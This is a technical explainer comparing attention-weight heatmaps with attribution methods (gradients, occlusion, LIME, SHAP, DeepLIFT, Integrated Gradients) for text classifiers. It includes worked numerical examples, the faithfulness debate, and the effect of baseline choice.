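# Attention scores compared with gradient, occlusion, LIME, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients explanations: agreement and computational cost

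## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

One common way to explain how a language model classified a text is to give each word a number for how much it mattered. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, show this for a 51-word movie review. The reviewer thought about leaving the theater after 15 minutes, watched to the end, and calls the film a waste of time. A classifier that scores reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) gives this one 0.01. Jain and Wallace print the review as a heatmap, with stronger shading behind words with higher numbers, and "waste" stands out.

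That looks like an explanation. Most readers will conclude that "waste" produced the verdict, and most would have picked the same word themselves.

The numbers behind the shading are attention weights. The model computes them anyway when it makes a prediction, so this heatmap takes almost no extra computation. Other methods produce the same kind of heatmap but calculate it differently. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a word's representation. Occlusion removes one word and records how far the output moves. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients measure what each word contributes relative to a neutral input, called the baseline. Researchers call these attribution methods because their purpose is to compute such numbers, whereas attention weights are a by-product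 of prediction. If attention gave the same numbers as these methods, few people would bother to run them. If the numbers differ, either one of the heatmaps is misleading or they measure different things, and somebody who sees only one heatmap can't tell which.

An importance score is a number that a method assigns to one input token (roughly, one word) to measure how much that token mattered to one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result of an attribution method as a list of numbers that divides credit or blame for a prediction among the parts of the input. Each score applies to only one prediction, so "waste" can score high in this review and close to zero in a review of a documentary about landfill.

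### From words to a verdict, and back

Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units in the model's vocabulary. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, each token is a whole word, and the vocabulary for their larger collection of movie reviews has 13,916 words. Newer models mostly use pieces of words, so a rare word can take up several tokens. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) used about 37,000 such pieces for English and German together. Because a model calculates with numbers, it represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that it learns during training. In the standard model of Vaswani and colleagues, the list has 512 entries.

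The embeddings then go through a series of layers, which multiply them by learned numbers and apply simple non-linear functions. For a two-way choice such as negative or positive, the end product is a single number of any size, the logit. A fixed formula squeezes the logit z into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of about −4.6 gives the review's probability of 0.01. With more than two labels, the model produces one logit per label and converts them together into probabilities that add up to 1. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass, or F for short.

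A word's importance can depend on whether a method explains the logit or the probability. If deleting a word raises the logit by 1, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73 when the logit starts at 0, but only from 0.010 to 0.027 when it starts at the review's −4.6. In the second case, the word seems to matter little if the method explains the probability. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit when a model has several classes.

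The gradient is a list of slopes, one for every number in every embedding. Each slope is the change in the output divided by a very small change in that number. If the slope for one number in the embedding of "waste" is 2, raising that number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. Finding the slopes by changing one number at a time and rerunning the model would take 26,112 extra runs for a text of 51 tokens with 512 numbers each. A backward pass, or B, finds them all in one sweep. It starts at the output and works back layer by layer, combining the slopes of the individual layers by the chain rule of calculus. Developers train models with the same procedure, but they use the slopes to adjust the learned numbers. The method for computing gradient explanations therefore already existed when people began to want them.

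### Attention as a weighted average

Between the embeddings and the prediction, the classifier has to combine 51 vectors into one. It could average them equally. Attention instead takes a weighted average, and the model computes the weights separately for each input. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention for translation, where each new word of the French sentence depends on different words of the English one.

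The calculation begins with a small learned function that gives each vector hᵢ a relevance score eᵢ, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. The model then multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

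Suppose the whole text is "what a waste" and the relevance scores are 0, 0 and 2.08. The exponentials are 1, 1 and 8, so the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The vector c is 0.8 times the vector for "waste" plus 0.1 times each of the other two, and the final layer computes the logit from c alone. An attention weight is therefore the share, between 0 and 1, that a token's vector has in a weighted average partway through the model's computation. Reading it as the word's importance to the prediction requires a further assumption, even if that reading feels natural when a heatmap highlights "waste".

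The size of this assumption depends partly on what the vectors are. In Jain and Wallace's main experiments, they come from an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. Such a network reads a text one token at a time and updates a vector, called the hidden state, at every step. Their version reads in both directions and keeps a hidden state for each position, so the vector at "waste" can contain information about every other word in the review. Bahdanau and colleagues similarly describe each vector in their own recurrent model as holding information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the nearby words. A single attention layer on top of the LSTM produces one weight for each of the 51 words, so there is only one heatmap to draw.

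Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which uses attention throughout instead of recurrence and is now the basis of nearly all large language models. Each layer gives every token a new vector, built from a weighted average over the tokens of the text. The weights come from relevance scores, which are computed by multiplying a query vector from the token being updated with a key vector from each token it might draw on. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate heads that each have their own learned parameters. The original transformer has six layers in the encoder, which processes the input, and six in the decoder, which generates the output, with eight heads in each attention layer.

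BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that many later comparisons use, has 144 attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) cites this figure from an early study that switched the heads off one at a time. On a text of 51 tokens, each head produces 51 × 51 = 2,601 weights, for a total of 374,544. Getting one number per word requires choosing which weights to use and how to combine them. A transformer's attention heatmap therefore depends on these choices, and a finding about the single attention layer on an LSTM may not apply to it.

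### Faithful or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be good. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

A hypothetical system shows how an explanation can be plausible and useful without being faithful. The system draws heatmaps over text, highlighting random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content-word heatmaps more convincing, trust the model more when they see them, and make better decisions as a result. But the heatmaps are unfaithful, because the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

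Nobody would build this on purpose, but people may end up with a milder version without noticing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because one that looked like nonsense would at least put the judge on guard.

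The heatmap with "waste" is plausible, but examining it more closely won't show whether it is faithful, because people judge it by what they would have relied on themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. They also prefer to measure faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail. Researchers can't directly observe a model's decision process and compare an explanation with it, so they rely on indirect tests with differing assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

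### How the dispute arose

For several years, few people questioned whether attention explains a model's predictions. Bahdanau and colleagues read their first heatmaps as showing which source words the model treated as more important, and Vaswani and colleagues mentioned that self-attention could make models more interpretable as a side benefit. Medical researchers readily adopted the idea. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, used attention to identify influential past visits in health records, tested the model on 14 million visits, and presented it as clinically interpretable. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, had a physician assess the passages that attention selected as grounds for each diagnosis or treatment code. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation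 Erasure*, called attention an important way to explain neural models, although they proposed erasing parts of the input or of the model's internal representations and observing the effect.

Jain and Wallace wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the assumption behind these heatmaps. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They compared the weights with gradients and occlusion, then substituted other weights and watched the output, and concluded that attention is not explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within the year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with other methods convincing, but objected to the substituted weights and argued that the answer depends on what one means by explanation. Serrano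 and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, studied the question separately by deleting attention weights. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, tabulate 28 contributions to the literature around these three papers. More than half of those that ran experiments used recurrent networks, some alongside other models.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still lists attention heatmaps among the ways to show which patches of a tissue slide drove a model's decision. It warns that attention weights capture correlation, not causation, and advises checking them against regions that experts have marked.

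Researchers have since compared attention with the attribution methods by measuring agreement, which is how similar two methods' scores or rankings are for the same prediction of the same model. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) points out that such comparisons are possible because all the methods produce the same kind of output, even though the theory behind them differs. Researchers also compare a method's top-scored words with the human rationale, the words that annotators marked as justifying a label. This comparison provides evidence about plausibility.

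The last is computational cost, which researchers can count in forward and backward passes. Reading the attention weights requires no passes beyond the one that made the prediction. Occlusion takes one more forward pass for every word, so 51 for the movie review, which is less practical for a million reviews than for one. Images take even longer because they have far more pixels than a review has words. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that blanking out the pixels of one image one by one can take several hours, while methods that send a signal back through the network need a single backward pass.

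## How does each method compute its scores?

In a classifier with one attention layer and one head, such as Jain and Wallace's LSTM, the importance score of token t is its attention weight αₜ, which is the token's share in the weighted average. The user has no choices to make when computing this score.

### Attention across heads and layers

Transformers leave more to decide. Many transformer classifiers, BERT among them, put an extra marker in front of the text, the classification token, and compute the prediction from the vector this token has after the last layer. The natural weights to read are therefore the ones with which the classification token draws on the other tokens. Every head has its own set, and Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give the two most common ways of merging K heads:

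mean: sₜ = (αₜ⁽¹⁾ + … + αₜ⁽ᴷ⁾) / K

maximum: sₜ = max(αₜ⁽¹⁾, …, αₜ⁽ᴷ⁾)

Taking the mean attention score across heads can rank words differently from taking the maximum. Suppose one head gives "waste" 0.6 and "boring" 0.3, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.5. "Boring" has the higher mean (0.40 against 0.35), but "waste" has the higher maximum (0.6 against 0.5). Neither score can be negative, so neither shows whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

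Layers are harder to merge than heads. Earlier layers mix the token vectors, so a high weight on the position of "a" in the last layer may reflect information that came from "waste". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Its raw attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers to trace the weights back to the input tokens.

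Rollout has to allow for the residual connection, a shortcut that adds each token's old vector to the output of the attention step. If V holds the token vectors and W the attention weights, averaged over heads, the new vectors are V + WV, which equals (W + I)V. Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Halving the sum makes every row add up to 1 again:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

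For L layers, the rollout is the matrix product R = A_L … A₂A₁, and the scores are the classification token's row of R.

Here is a small case with two layers and three tokens: the classification token, "a" and "waste". In the first layer, every token gives "waste" a weight of 0.6 and the other two positions 0.2 each. After adding the identity matrix and halving, A₁ is:

| | from classification token | from "a" | from "waste" |
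|---|---|---|---|
| to classification token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| to "a" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| to "waste" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the second layer, the classification token gives 0.4 to itself, 0.4 to "a" and 0.2 to "waste". The same correction turns this row into (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Its row of the product A₂A₁ is then

0.7 × (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) + 0.2 × (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.45, 0.20, 0.35)

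The last layer's raw weight for "a" is twice its weight for "waste". Rollout gives "waste" the higher score because it counts every route from "waste" to the final vector. That score is 0.35, of which 0.21 comes through the classification token's first-layer vector, 0.06 through the vector at "a" and 0.08 through the vector at "waste".

Attention flow, the other method that Abnar and Zuidema proposed, uses the same matrices but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. A maximum-flow algorithm then finds how much could pass between the final vector and each input token. A route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along it. In the example, "waste" gets 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 and "a" gets 0.4, a ratio of 1.5, compared with 1.75 in rollout. Deeper models need the algorithm because their routes share pipes, so the route capacities can't simply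 be added. According to *AtMan* (2023), attention flow requires too much computation for large language models.

Both methods use only the attention weights and leave out the layers' other computations. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, without claiming that the model's hidden states evolve that way. Rollout also doesn't account for which class the user wants explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. It produces the same heatmap for "why negative?" and "why not positive?".

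In models that generate text, each token can draw only on earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow will therefore favour the start of the text unless the user corrects for this. *AtMan* adapted rollout to such a model for images and found large artifacts at the last two image patches.

### Occlusion

If f(x) is the output for the full text, usually the logit of one class, occlusion gives token t the score

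sₜ = f(x) − f(x without t)

Occlusion removes one token at a time and subtracts the model's output without that token from its output on the full text. For example, if a movie review has a logit of −4.6, and −2.6 without "waste", then "waste" gets a score of −2 because its presence lowered the logit by 2.

Occlusion can remove a token in different ways. Deleting the token shortens the text and moves every later word forward by one place. Abnar and Zuidema instead replace it with the token that stands for unknown words, and record the change in the probability of the correct class. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?*, set the token's embedding to zero. A model may well respond differently to each of these changes.

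Occlusion is easy to understand, but it handles redundancy badly. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the DeepLIFT paper, shows this with a tiny network. In the review example, suppose that "boring" and "waste" are both present and that either one alone is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so both words score 0, although the output would be 0 if both were removed. The scores correctly measure the effect of removing each word alone, but they are a poor guide to what produced the output.

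### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes many words at once, in many combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, since it needs only the outputs. The method relies on the idea that a model too complicated to summarize as a whole may still behave roughly like a weighted sum of words near one particular text.

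For text, the procedure runs as follows:

1. List the distinct words and represent the full text as a row of ones, one for each word.
2. Make masked copies. For each copy, pick at random how many words to remove and then which ones, and mark the removed words with zeros.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy z by its closeness to the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
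5. Fit a linear model g to the outputs, so that the weighted squared error Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² is as small as possible. The coefficient of each word is its importance score.

Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to K words. They select these with the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of the selected words by least squares. The other words get no score. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the default software uses ridge regression instead, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. They also write that LIME for text removes all occurrences of a word together, so a word that appears three times gets one score.

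The width σ strongly affects how much weight LIME gives to distant copies. For text, LIME uses the cosine distance, which is 1 − √(k/d) for a copy that keeps k of d words. With four distinct words, a copy that keeps three is at distance 0.13 and one that keeps a single word is at distance 0.5. If σ is 1, their weights are 0.98 and 0.78, so the distant copy counts nearly as much as the close one. If σ is 0.25, the weights are 0.75 and 0.02, so the distant copy hardly counts.

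In the review with two redundant words, the model's output is 1 for the full text, 1 with only "boring", 1 with only "waste" and 0 with neither. If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit gives each word 0.5. As σ shrinks, the copy with neither word loses its influence. The remaining three copies all have an output of 1, so the fit flattens and both scores fall towards 0, which is what occlusion gave. Each word can therefore score anything from 0 to 0.5 depending on σ, which most readers of a heatmap never see. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) makes a related objection, that nothing guarantees LIME's samples will leave the region where the output is flat.

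The fit can also be poor. With equal weights, the line in this example predicts 1.25 for the full text, but the model gives 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be so non-linear around a text that no linear explanation is faithful, and they suggest reporting how well the fit matches the sampled outputs. They consider the method fairly robust to the randomness of the samples because distant copies get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, argues that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

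LIME can still reveal that a classifier has learned a quirk of its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out texts. For one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

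Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's weights and penalties rest on rules of thumb. They derive a different weighting that makes the coefficients Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain among players. To find a word's Shapley value, one adds the words to an empty text in every possible order and averages the change in the output when that word is added. Whichever of "boring" and "waste" is added first raises the output by 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5. Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP values.

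### Gradients

Gradient methods remove no words. For token t, with embedding eₜ, the backward pass gives the slopes gₜ = ∂f/∂eₜ, and the user has to reduce this list to a single number. Lopardo and colleagues describe four ways of doing so. For an embedding of just two numbers, (1, −0.5), and slopes of (−3, 4), they give:

| Reduction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−3 + 4) / 2 | 0.5 |
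| L1 norm | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| L2 norm | √(9 + 16) | 5 |
| Gradient × input | (−3 × 1) + (4 × −0.5) | −5 |

The L2 norm of the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a token's embedding, and it can't be negative. If the embedding moves a very small distance, the largest possible change in the output is that distance times the norm. In the mean, slopes of opposite sign cancel, so a token can score near zero even when the output is very sensitive to it.

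Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues derive it as an estimate of occlusion. Erasing a token by setting its embedding to zero changes that embedding by −eₜ. If the slopes stayed the same all the way to zero, the output would change by −gₜ · eₜ, and so

f(x) − f(x without t) ≈ gₜ · eₜ

The score of −5 means the word seems to have lowered the output by 5. Unlike the norms, gradient × input keeps the sign. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, every method they try gives the word "questionable" in a movie review a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input show it as counting against the film.

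The estimate fails when the slope changes between zero and the input's actual value. Much of a network consists of functions that change slope abruptly, such as ReLU(u), which equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). When x is just below 10, gradient × input gives it a score of 0. When x is just above 10, the slope is 1 and the score jumps to a little over 10, although the output is still close to 0.

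The opposite failure, called saturation, is probably the best-known argument against plain gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function of one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient × input are both 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1. For the same reason, a word can look irrelevant when its effect on the model's output has already reached its maximum.

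### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to measure the slopes along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input x. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line between the two, averages the slope over the line, and multiplies the average by the distance covered. For each number i in the input,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Adding up the results for all the numbers in a token's embedding gives the token's score.

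In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 when x is between 0 and 1, and 0 when x is between 1 and 2. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so the software takes m evenly spaced steps and averages the gradients it finds there:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

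With five steps in the example, the gradients at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, which gives a score of 0.8. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96.

One can tell that 0.8 is too low without knowing the right answer for x, because of a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated Gradients scores add up exactly to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since summing slope times distance along a path gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum every time and taking more steps along the path if it doesn't match.

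Completeness also gives the scores a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) interprets each score as a portion of the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore report that, in a model predicting whether a molecule is active against a certain target, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one prediction and all other pairs −3%. Attention weights, however, add up to 1 for every text and every output, so their sum carries no information about the prediction.

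Sundararajan and colleagues trained a model to predict what type of answer a question calls for, then applied Integrated Gradients to it. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for a number, but the model also used "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

More than one way of dividing the credit satisfies completeness. Consider min(a, b), the smaller of two inputs, with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Along the straight line, a is always the smaller input, so the slope for b is always 0. Integrated Gradients therefore gives a the full score of 1 and b a score of 0. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because raising either input alone leaves the minimum at 0. Both divisions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them seems somewhat subjective. They defend the straight line by proving that no other single path always gives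 equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also explains the difference from a baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the reference, but it replaces the many small steps with one large one. The user runs the model on the reference and on the actual input and records the activation (the output value) of every unit in both runs. Each unit then has a difference-from-reference, written Δ. DeepLIFT works backward from the output and divides each unit's Δ among the units that feed into it, so that the contributions C always add up:

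Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

This is the same guarantee as completeness when applied from the output back to the input. DeepLIFT uses multipliers to carry contributions through several layers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference it came from, m = C / Δx, so it is a kind of slope over a large step. Multipliers combine across layers as ordinary slopes do in the chain rule. DeepLIFT multiplies them along each route and then adds the results.

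DeepLIFT has a rule for each type of unit. The Linear rule covers weighted sums, where an input with weight w contributes w × Δx. The Rescale rule covers functions of one input, such as ReLU, and sets the multiplier to Δy / Δx.

These two rules are enough for the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x = 2 and a reference of 0. The inner sum u = 1 − x goes from 1 to −1, so Δu = −2. ReLU(u) goes from 1 to 0, a difference of −1, so the Rescale rule gives a multiplier of −1 / −2 = 0.5. The subtractions before and after the ReLU each have a multiplier of −1. The product of the three multipliers is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Multiplying this by Δx = 2 gives a score of 1, the same as Integrated Gradients.

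The Rescale rule gives all the credit for min(a, b) to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, since both inputs matter to a minimum, and they added a third rule, RevealCancel. This rule separates the positive and negative parts of the difference entering a unit, then averages each part's effect when added before the other part and when added after it. Each input then gets half the credit for the minimum.

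The following table shows the scores for the three toy functions. In every column, the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of 0.

| Method | 1 − ReLU(1 − x), x = 2 | Either of two words suffices | min(a, b), a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| LIME, all masked copies weighted equally | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
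| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

So the attribution methods disagree even about one-line functions whose behavior is fully known. On a purely linear function, they would all score each input as its weight times its value, as long as removing an input means setting it to 0.

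DeepLIFT has a weakness that Integrated Gradients lacks, which is that its scores depend on how somebody wrote the network. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that give the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in where they subtract the 1. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only the slopes of the overall function. Sundararajan and colleagues count this difference against DeepLIFT because they think an explanation shouldn't change with unimportant details of the implementation. Someone who cares about the internal steps of a particular network could reply that an explanation should reflect those details.

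DeepLIFT's rules cover weighted sums with fixed weights and functions of a single input. An attention layer multiplies attention weights by vectors, both of which depend on the text, and DeepLIFT has no rule for dividing the credit for such a product. The gates of an LSTM present the same problem, and Shrikumar and colleagues list recurrent networks among their open questions. Software that offers DeepLIFT for these models therefore has to handle the products in some other way.

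The comparisons include two more methods, which combine Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with SHAP values. Grad-SHAP, which builds on Integrated Gradients, draws baselines at random from a set, takes gradients at random points between them and the input, and averages the resulting scores. Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT, computes SHAP values for small components of the network and passes them backward as multipliers, using the average input as the reference.

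### The choice of baseline

Completeness requires the scores to sum to f(x) − f(x′), so changing the baseline x′ changes the difference being explained. In the saturation example, x = 2 scores 2 against a baseline of −1, 1 against 0, 0.5 against 0.5, and 0 against 1, because the output is already 1 at that last baseline. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give the same score in each case, and each score is correct for its baseline.

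The effect on a text classifier can be just as large. Suppose the baseline for the movie review consists entirely of padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length. If the model's logit for the padding is 0, the scores must add up to −4.6. If the model is biased towards negative verdicts and its logit for the padding is −3.9, a probability of 0.02, the scores add up to only −0.7. "Waste" might then score close to zero, even though the model gives the review a 99% probability of being negative.

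Changing the baseline can also reverse the ranking of the inputs. For the function a + b with a = 3 and b = 2, a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of 3 and 2, while a baseline of (2, 0) gives scores of 1 and 2. Every Integrated Gradients score contains the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′, the input minus its baseline value, so an input equal to its baseline value gets a score of 0 regardless of how the model uses it.

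Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that produces an output close to zero and contains no signal of its own. To show why a near-zero output isn't enough, they describe an image of a microscope, subtly altered until the model gives it a score of zero for "elephant". Using that image as the baseline would leave traces of the alteration in the heatmap. For text, they recommend embeddings of all zeros because, they argue, training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. They acknowledge that this input doesn't correspond to any real text. In their translation experiment, they zeroed every embedding except those of the start and end markers.

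Shrikumar and colleagues suggest first deciding what to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they used an empty background. For DNA, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled versions of the sequence, averaging the scores over several shuffles. Sarpong and Commey also list the average input, random training examples and, for sentences, a paraphrase as common choices. Scores measured against a paraphrase would explain why this wording got a different verdict from another wording of the same thought, which is a valid question but not the same as why the review got 0.01.

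Most methods without an explicit baseline have an implicit one. Shrikumar and colleagues note that gradient × input amounts to a comparison with zero, and occlusion and LIME compare the text with whatever replaces a removed word. Only the plain gradient has no baseline, but it describes the output only at a single point. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) used the padding token as the baseline wherever a method needed one, so those methods' scores for a review measure how it differs from a blank text.

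## Why can attention and the other methods disagree about the same prediction?

Attention and the attribution methods can rank words differently even in a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a classifier reads the four-token review "film was dull ." and computes its logit as a weighted sum:

f = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + α₃s₃ + α₄s₄

Here αₜ is the attention weight of token t. Its value contribution sₜ is the logit the model would output if token t had all the weight, so a negative sₜ pushes the prediction towards "negative". *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) studies a model of this form and calls sₜ the token's polarity score. As in the simplest version of that model, we assume that a token's polarity score and its relevance score (the number that softmax turns into an attention weight) don't depend on the other tokens.

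| Token | Attention weight α | Value contribution s | Gradient × input, attention held fixed | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| was | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| dull | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 | −1.24 |
| . | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |

The logit is 0.1 + 0 − 1.2 + 0 = −1.1, which gives the review a probability of 0.25 of being positive.

Attention ranks the full stop first, with 40% of the weight, but the full stop adds nothing to the sum because its value contribution is 0. The attention weight doesn't reflect what the token's vector contains. It also has no sign, so it can't show that "film" and "dull", which get fairly similar weights, push the logit in opposite directions.

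Gradient × input corrects both faults if the software treats the attention weights as fixed numbers. In this model, sₜ is the dot product of the embedding eₜ and a learned vector w, so the slopes for token t are αₜw. Multiplying them by the embedding gives αₜsₜ, which is −1.2 for "dull" and 0 for the full stop. The L2 norm of the same slopes is αₜ times the length of w. Since w is the same for every token, the norm ranks the tokens in the same order as attention, with the full stop first. One backward pass can therefore produce one score that supports the attention heatmap and another that contradicts it.

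Occlusion agrees that "dull" matters most, but it gives the full stop the second-largest score. Removing token t leaves the other relevance scores alone, so the other weights keep their proportions. They still have to add up to 1, so softmax in effect divides each of them by 1 − αₜ. The sum that remains is f − αₜsₜ, and the new logit is

f(x without t) = (f − αₜsₜ) / (1 − αₜ)

Subtracting this from f gives the occlusion score:

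f − (f − αₜsₜ) / (1 − αₜ) = αₜ(sₜ − f) / (1 − αₜ)

Removing the full stop raises the weight of "dull" from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowers the logit from −1.1 to −1.83. The logit changes by 0.73 even though the full stop contributes nothing itself, because its presence reduced the weight of "dull". The term sₜ − f means that occlusion compares each token with the weighted average of the whole text, so a token scores 0 when its s equals the logit, not when its s is 0.

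This effect also depends on how one removes the token. Replacing the full stop with a token that has the same relevance score and an s of 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and the full stop scores 0.

### The same comparison with many heads

Lopardo and colleagues derive formulas like these for a somewhat larger model, with one attention layer, any number of heads, and a position vector added to each word's embedding. Only the classification token's attention weights affect the logit. Each head multiplies its weighted average by learned numbers, and the logit is the mean of the heads' results.

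Their first theorem gives the exact gradient. With one head, it is

∇f = αₜ × u + αₜ(sₜ − f) × r

Here u is the gradient of the token's value contribution with respect to its embedding, and r is the gradient of its relevance score. With several heads, we average this expression over them. The expression has two terms because changing the embedding changes both what the token contributes to the logit and how much weight the token gets. Extra weight raises the logit only if sₜ is above the current average, which is why sₜ − f appears again.

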